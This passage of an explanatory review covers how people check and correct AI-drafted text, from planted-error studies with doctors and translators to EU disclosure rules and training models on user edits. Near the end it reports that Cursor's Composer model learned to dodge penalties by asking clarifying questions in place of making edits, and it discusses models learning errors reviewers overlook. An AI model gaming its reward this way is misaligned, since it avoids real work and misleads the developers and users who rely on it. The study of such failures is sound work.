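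Editors can also leave some of the draft's wording in place. One participant added a missing action to a description of the film *Tangled* but kept the draft's "the woman" for Rapunzel. Another changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce. If review were measured by counting edits, both people would count as having reviewed the text.

Researchers can directly measure how closely an editor checks a draft by adding known errors and counting how many the editor corrects. If they don't know the errors in advance, they can have two people review the draft separately and compare what they find, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. If one person finds eight errors, the other finds six, and both find the same four, the draft probably contained about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 errors. Together they found ten, so about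 two remain. The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to find, as the 45-degree turn seems to have been.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

For a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it.

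Most of the errors got through. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with a given error. If that range covers all four errors, the doctors missed 65 to 75% of them. They sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged.

Doctors missed the error in at least 65% of cases but left at most 45% of drafts unedited, so in at least 20% of cases a doctor edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. A clinic that checked only whether its doctors edited their drafts would have counted these cases as successful reviews.

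The doctors were satisfied with the arrangement, like the writers who thought their edited apologies sounded like them. Four out of five doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and three quarters considered the drafts safe.

Errors may be less common in practice than in the simulation, where four of 18 drafts contained them. In an earlier study of GPT-4's replies to patients, Mass General Brigham researchers found that 58% were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. If doctors missed unsafe replies as often as they missed the planted errors, about five of every 100 drafts would still be unsafe when they reached patients. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different drafts and definitions of an error. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything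 wrong.

Doctors may be more selective with their own patients than in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilot projects in which doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent. Time savings were inconsistent. These projects do not show how many errors the doctors overlooked, because nobody knew beforehand which drafts were wrong.

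Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, probably because the reviewer can compare the note with a recording or remember what was said. Similarly, an office manager who remembers the delivery can easily spot the wrong day. A doctor checking a drafted reply may have to look up a test result or a medication list first, and a fluent draft does not show that this is necessary. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

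### Marking the words most likely to be wrong

An editor might catch more errors if the software marked the doubtful words. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with professional translators, who are used to correcting machine output. Twenty-four of them edited translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. (A further 18 prepared the materials or judged the results.) The translators worked with one of four versions of the text:

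1. The translation had no highlights.
2. A program trained on errors that people had marked in other translations highlighted the words it predicted were wrong.
3. The highlights showed where the translation model was uncertain. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off, and a program marked the words whose probability varied most.
4. The highlights showed words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when they edited the same translation. This was meant to represent the best that an automatic system could hope to achieve.

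The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "not" or a changed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these than those without. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked every planted error in both languages. They might well have marked "Monday" in the office manager's email, where the model was guessing. They would be less useful for errors the model makes with confidence.

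No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Among those who worked both with and without highlights, two thirds were slower with them on the medical texts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster with them on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators often stop to check a term when they see a highlight in a medical text, while they can quickly fix a highlighted problem of style in a post. If so, they spent some of the extra time on the checking that highlights are supposed to encourage.

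Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with the highlights as without them, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. Only three people per language worked without highlights, so the results may partly reflect how those six happened to edit. The differences are another reason not to measure quality by the amount of editing.

Most of the translators did not think the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on the planted errors suggest they had. Several called the highlights a distraction because the marked words were often correct. More accurate highlights might not solve this, since only one of the translators given highlights based on other professionals' edits said they made the work faster and easier. Some translators noticed errors that were not highlighted and went back to checking every sentence.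 This is probably the safest way to use such highlights, but it gives up most of the time they could save.

Other aids address errors that an edit can introduce. InkSync warns about new information and has tools for verifying it and auditing the finished text. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this combination as a way to reduce factual errors. For audio description, Do and colleagues propose showing the draft only after the editor has watched the video once. They have not tested this, but it might have helped more editors include the baking powder, which nearly everyone who started without a draft mentioned.

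### Editorial review under the EU AI Act

European law now gives legal weight to human review of AI text. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules.

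The law makes an exception for text that meets two conditions. The content must have "undergone a process of human review or editorial control", as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for the publication.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July require a substantive review for this exception, and any material change by AI after the final approval ends the exception. An editor who approves an article and then has a model shorten two paragraphs would therefore have to review the changes or disclose the use of AI. If the software had locked the rest of the article, the editor would have to reread only those two paragraphs.

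Much everyday writing falls outside the rule. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says that under the draft guidelines "published" means accessible to an indefinite and fairly large number of readers, which excludes private messages and internal documents. The office manager's email and the doctors' replies to patients would not need a label under this rule. A hospital's public advice on vaccines probably would need one, unless someone had reviewed it and the hospital took editorial responsibility.

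The exception depends on how the publisher reviewed the text, not on whether the text is correct. The doctors in the simulation were qualified, read the drafts and often edited them, but they left most of the planted errors in. An editor could likewise read an AI-written article attentively, improve its style and miss a wrong figure. The publisher might still qualify for the exception, and readers would then get an incorrect article without a label.

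An edit history is also weak evidence that a review was substantive, since a reviewer may check a good draft carefully and change nothing, or edit a draft heavily and still miss its worst error. A publisher would have stronger evidence if it recorded which claims the reviewer checked and against which sources. It could also occasionally plant a few errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and before publication remove any that the reviewers missed. That would show how much its review process catches, which can't be learned from the number of edits or the reviewers' confidence.

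## Records of real use: how people correct models and what models learn from it

In an experiment, researchers decide whether participants correct a draft by hand or by telling the model what to change. Chat logs, the stored messages between users and a chatbot, show what people ask for when nobody has set them a task. Companies also train models on records of use, so one person's correction can affect what a model later writes for other people.

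### What people ask for after the first draft

In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) analysed 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The sessions date from 2023 and 2024, and each contains at least two messages in English from the user. GPT-4o sorted users' follow-up messages into types, such as changing the style or adding content, and the researchers validated its classifications by hand. They then used principal component analysis, the method DimSteer uses to find its sliders, to see which types occurred together.

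People commonly followed up by restating or expanding their request, asking questions about the text, asking for more versions, or asking for changes to what the model had written. Each of these follow-ups appeared in roughly 18 to 30% of sessions. For example, someone who wanted a catchy email subject for a handmade-shoe business then asked for ten more. Seven patterns accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation between sessions. Most of these patterns consisted of a single type of follow-up, partly because sessions were short, with two follow-ups on average.

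Praise, complaints and thanks appeared in only 1 to 5% of sessions, so a company that wants to know whether users liked a text usually has to infer it from what they did next.

The content people added was mostly information only they could know, such as their work experience for a cover letter or a personal story for a speech. The delivery day in the office manager's email is the same kind of information.

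People also bring their own text to a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that writing was the most common use at work. According to National Review, writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user supplied. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists editing, critiquing, translation and summaries among these requests, so corrections may make up far less than two thirds of writing messages. But only about a third of writing messages asked for a text from scratch, the task set in most of the writing experiments.

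### Guessing the next request

If people's requests for changes follow a few patterns, a chatbot might be able to offer the right request as a button. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested this on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. A language model read each conversation three times and picked out the last request to revise something the chatbot had produced. Kikuta kept a conversation only if all three readings agreed. Further filtering left 12,298 requests, each from a different user. People most often wanted code revised, followed by documents.

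Eight models each made five guesses at each of the 1,136 most recent requests, based on the conversation before it. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, broke the real request into separate changes and counted a guess as correct only if it covered all of them. On a sample of 100 guesses, it agreed with a human judge on 93.

| Source of the five guesses | Real request among them | When it added no new information | When it added new information |
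|---|---|---|---|
| The same five popular requests every time | 17% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 13% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47% | 57% | 18% |

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right with its first guess 28% of the time. It did well on requests for a single change (66% with five guesses) and badly on those for three or more (13%). The averages in the table imply that roughly a quarter of requests added new information. In one, the chatbot had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which hadn't come up earlier in the conversation. Similarly, a model could guess that the office manager wants a friendlier second sentence, but not that the laptops came on Wednesday.

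Kikuta also trained a small model to predict when the guesses would be good enough to show. At one setting, 62% of the lists it approved for GPT-6.1 Sol contained the real request. But the chatbot then made suggestions 72% less often, and users would have seen only 37% of the correct guesses. Kikuta did not test the suggestions on users. The median request in the test was 41 characters long, so reading five suggestions could easily take longer than typing the request.

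### What happens outside the chat

A chat log doesn't record edits the user makes after copying the text somewhere else. If the office manager pastes the email into a mail program and changes "Monday" to "Wednesday" there, the draft in the log appears to have needed no correction. This is probably common, since most of the office workers Laban and colleagues surveyed transferred a chatbot's changes into their own drafts by hand.

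In a chat log, someone who gives up after the first answer looks the same as someone who is satisfied with it, and both log studies exclude these people. Mysore and colleagues started from 20.5 million Bing Copilot sessions, of which only 2.8 million were in English and had a second message from the user. Kikuta kept only conversations with a request for a revision. The percentages therefore describe only people who continued after the first answer. Because the logs contain only instructions, they also don't show that people prefer giving instructions to retyping.

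### How a correction becomes training data

Software that learns from corrections made by hand has to store both the model's draft and the user's version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents each case as a request $x$, a draft $y$ and an edited version $y'$. If the user changes nothing, $y' = y$.

Suppose the manager asks for "a short email to a colleague about the laptops in our corridor" and corrects the draft like this:

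- **Draft:** "The supplier delivered your team's laptops on Monday. You have left them blocking our corridor ever since. Please collect them by Friday."
- **Edited version:** "The supplier delivered your team's laptops on Wednesday. They are still in our corridor. Please collect them by Friday."

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other. Counted in words, changing the day takes 1 edit and changing the second sentence takes 7 (four replacements and three deletions), for a total of 8, or 0.36 per word of the 22-word draft. The distance measures only how much the wording changed, so the wrong day counts one seventh as much as the rude sentence, though it might cause more trouble. *MindCopilot* proposes a "knowledge-aware" distance that is meant to capture the mental effort of an edit.

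A developer can use the same pair of texts in four ways:

1. A model describes the preference in words, for example "does not blame colleagues for delays", and the program adds this to the prompt for the next email.
2. The developer trains the model to write the edited version when it receives the request.
3. The developer trains the model to prefer the edited version to the draft.
4. The developer trains a second model to predict the edit distance of any draft, and then trains the writing model to produce drafts with a low predicted distance.

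Only the first leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It also produces something the user can read and correct. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues took this approach in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). Their program stored a description of the preference behind each edit, then used the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks to write the next text. Its summaries and emails needed less editing than those from the alternatives they tried, but a language model simulated the user and made all the edits.

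The third way usually relies on a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair, training tries to increase

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The value rises when the edited version becomes more probable, relative to the old model, than the draft does. The two emails begin with the same seven words, which contribute equally to both terms and cancel out, so training acts on the text from "Monday" or "Wednesday" onwards.

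An edit shows where a text changed but not why. Earlier work had people supply the reason. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked people to mark faulty spans in a model's long answers and label each fault, for example as irrelevant or factually wrong. They trained a separate scoring model for each group of faults and used the scores to reward the writing model part by part, instead of once for the whole answer. This gave better answers than training on people's preferences between whole answers. In the email, an annotator could mark the date as false and the second sentence as rude, and the training would treat these as separate problems. But few users would label their corrections for a company's benefit, while many already edit drafts because they need the text.

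### Thorough and partial editors

The best use of edits depends on how thoroughly people make them. Misra and colleagues compared several training methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the user and made the edits, following hidden preferences such as a professional greeting or a question-and-answer format. In one version of the experiment, it edited each draft to satisfy all its preferences, and in the other, only a random selection of them each time.

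The table shows the average edit distance over 200 new tasks, divided by draft length. In these tests, the simulated user always edited thoroughly.

| Training | Summaries, trained on thorough edits | Summaries, trained on partial edits | Emails, trained on thorough edits | Emails, trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Write the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
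| Prefer the edited version to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training a model to write the edited version improved its summaries when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. This fits the paper's theory, because a partly corrected text is a poor example to imitate. It is still better than the draft, so partial edits should harm preference training less. In practice, though, models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves, and with thorough edits their summaries were worse than with no training.

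Combining the two gave by far the best summaries but barely improved the emails when edits were partial. The last method trains several models and gradually favours whichever one users edit least. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues did not test the fourth use of edits, training against a predicted edit distance, because it was hard to implement. They leave a study with human users to future work.

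### Edits that a model should not learn

The manager's email also shows a danger in imitating edits. The request never mentioned the delivery day, so a model trained to answer it with "Wednesday" learns to state a day it can't know, and next time the day may be wrong.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical consultations for which an AI product had drafted part of the clinical note and a clinician had edited it. Unlike chat logs, these records include the actual hand edits. The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the information given to the model did not support. The clinician may have remembered something from the examination or seen a new test result.

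The researchers could not publish those notes, so they built a comparable dataset from 5,821 public hospital records. Three small open models summarized each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match the content and style of what a clinician had written. The researchers then trained the small models to write the edited versions.

After this training, the summaries contained more of what clinicians consider important. For Qwen2.5-7B, a score for overlap with the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380. But its factual accuracy score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 because the model had learned to add details that were not in the patient's records. Accuracy also fell for the other two models.

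To fix this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare each edit with the records and undo the unsupported ones before training. Nurse practitioners then compared the trained models' summaries of ten hospital stays with the untrained models' summaries. The model trained on all the edits wrote the less well-supported summary in eight of the ten cases. After training on the filtered edits, the summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases. The sample is small, but automated scores showed the same pattern. The filter is imperfect. For one model's drafts, it agreed with clinicians on 78% of the edits the researchers checked.

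Separating general improvements from personal taste is harder. Jeong and colleagues asked three experts whether each edit would suit clinicians in general or only reflected one person's habits, and all three agreed on just 64% of edits. Tastes also differ between groups of users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat users revise their prompts for stories, notes that these users seem to enjoy the clichés that experts edit out. A model that learned from them would not learn the corrections that professional writers made in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

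### Products that learn from what users accept

Some code editors already train on their users' reactions. Cursor, an editor for programmers, has a feature called Tab that suggests the next change as the user types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model behind it on accepted and rejected suggestions. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user does not accept, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

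$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so the model does best by making no suggestion when $p$ is lower. The company released updated versions to users several times a day and trained on their reactions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

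Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a controlled comparison, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, relies less directly on users' choices. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, a language model grades the suggestions during training, and records of what users accepted or rejected help the developers choose between versions. The developers count dismissed suggestions separately from ignored ones, and measure how much accepted text remains after 30 seconds and after five minutes. In one experiment, they kept the same model but stopped ignored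 suggestions from reappearing, and dismissals fell by 22.4%. Users can therefore reject a suggestion because of when or how it appears rather than because of its content.

Developers also have to decide how to interpret a user's inaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a suggestion as rejected if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. With a finished draft, inaction counts in the model's favour instead, because an unedited draft has an edit distance of zero.

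### Approved or merely unread

The main objection to learning from edits is that people may leave a passage unchanged either because they like it or because they didn't read it carefully. The doctors in the post-editing simulation sent many faulty replies unchanged. A model trained on such records may learn to make errors that readers overlook rather than to make fewer errors.

The harm this does depends on what people overlook. Suppose the model has not been given the delivery day. It can guess a day, which is wrong 80% of the time, or write "earlier this week", which is true but so vague that a manager who reads the draft replaces it half the time. The table shows how often three hypothetical managers would correct each version.

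| Manager | Guessed day | "Earlier this week" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every draft and notices every wrong day | 80% | 50% |
| Skips half the drafts at random | 40% | 25% |
| Reads every draft but notices only one wrong day in four | 20% | 50% |

With the first two managers, the true wording needs fewer edits, so training to reduce edits favours it. Skipping drafts at random weakens the signal but does not reverse it. With the third manager, training favours guessing, and 60% of the emails go out with the wrong day uncorrected. More data from this manager would only teach the model to guess more consistently.

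The simulated users who made partial edits resemble the second manager. They ignored a random selection of their preferences each time, so every preference eventually led to a correction. Misra and colleagues showed that a model can still learn from such edits, but their experiment did not include a fault that users consistently miss. Their proofs also assume that a user has some chance of turning any draft into the ideal version, which is not true of someone who never notices wrong dates.

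One argument for expecting users' edits to be of reasonable quality is that people edit texts they need themselves. This gives them more reason to edit carefully than paid annotators, who have no use for the text, but they can still miss errors.

A developer does not have to treat a lack of edits as approval. In the formula for preference training, the edited version $y'$ of an unedited draft is the same as the draft $y$, so the two terms are always equal and the draft has no effect on the model. By contrast, training a model to write the "edited" version reinforces an unedited draft, errors included, and training on edit distance gives it the best possible score. Preference training still cannot teach a model to avoid faults that nobody corrects, because these occur in both versions. The filter for clinical notes has a similar limit. It removes edits that a model should not learn, but it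 cannot add those that the clinician should have made.

Developers can also check later whether users have kept a text, as GitHub does. This works better for code than for prose, because a faulty program may fail within minutes, prompting the user to fix it, whereas an email with the wrong day stays unchanged once the manager has sent it.

Cursor's experience with Composer comes closest to a test of the objection. Part of the model's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than an automated benchmark because users are trying to get work done. In this case, though, the company found the problem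 through its own monitoring.

The incident shows that a model in commercial use can learn to avoid a penalty without doing the task better. Composer avoided criticism by writing less, so the incident does not show that a model will learn to hide errors in prose. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on edits from simulated editors who consistently overlook one kind of error, then measuring whether that error becomes more frequent. In a real product, the company could have experts check a random sample of the drafts that users left unedited. If they found errors in 10 of 100, the company would know how far to trust the rest, and could train the model on the experts' corrections.
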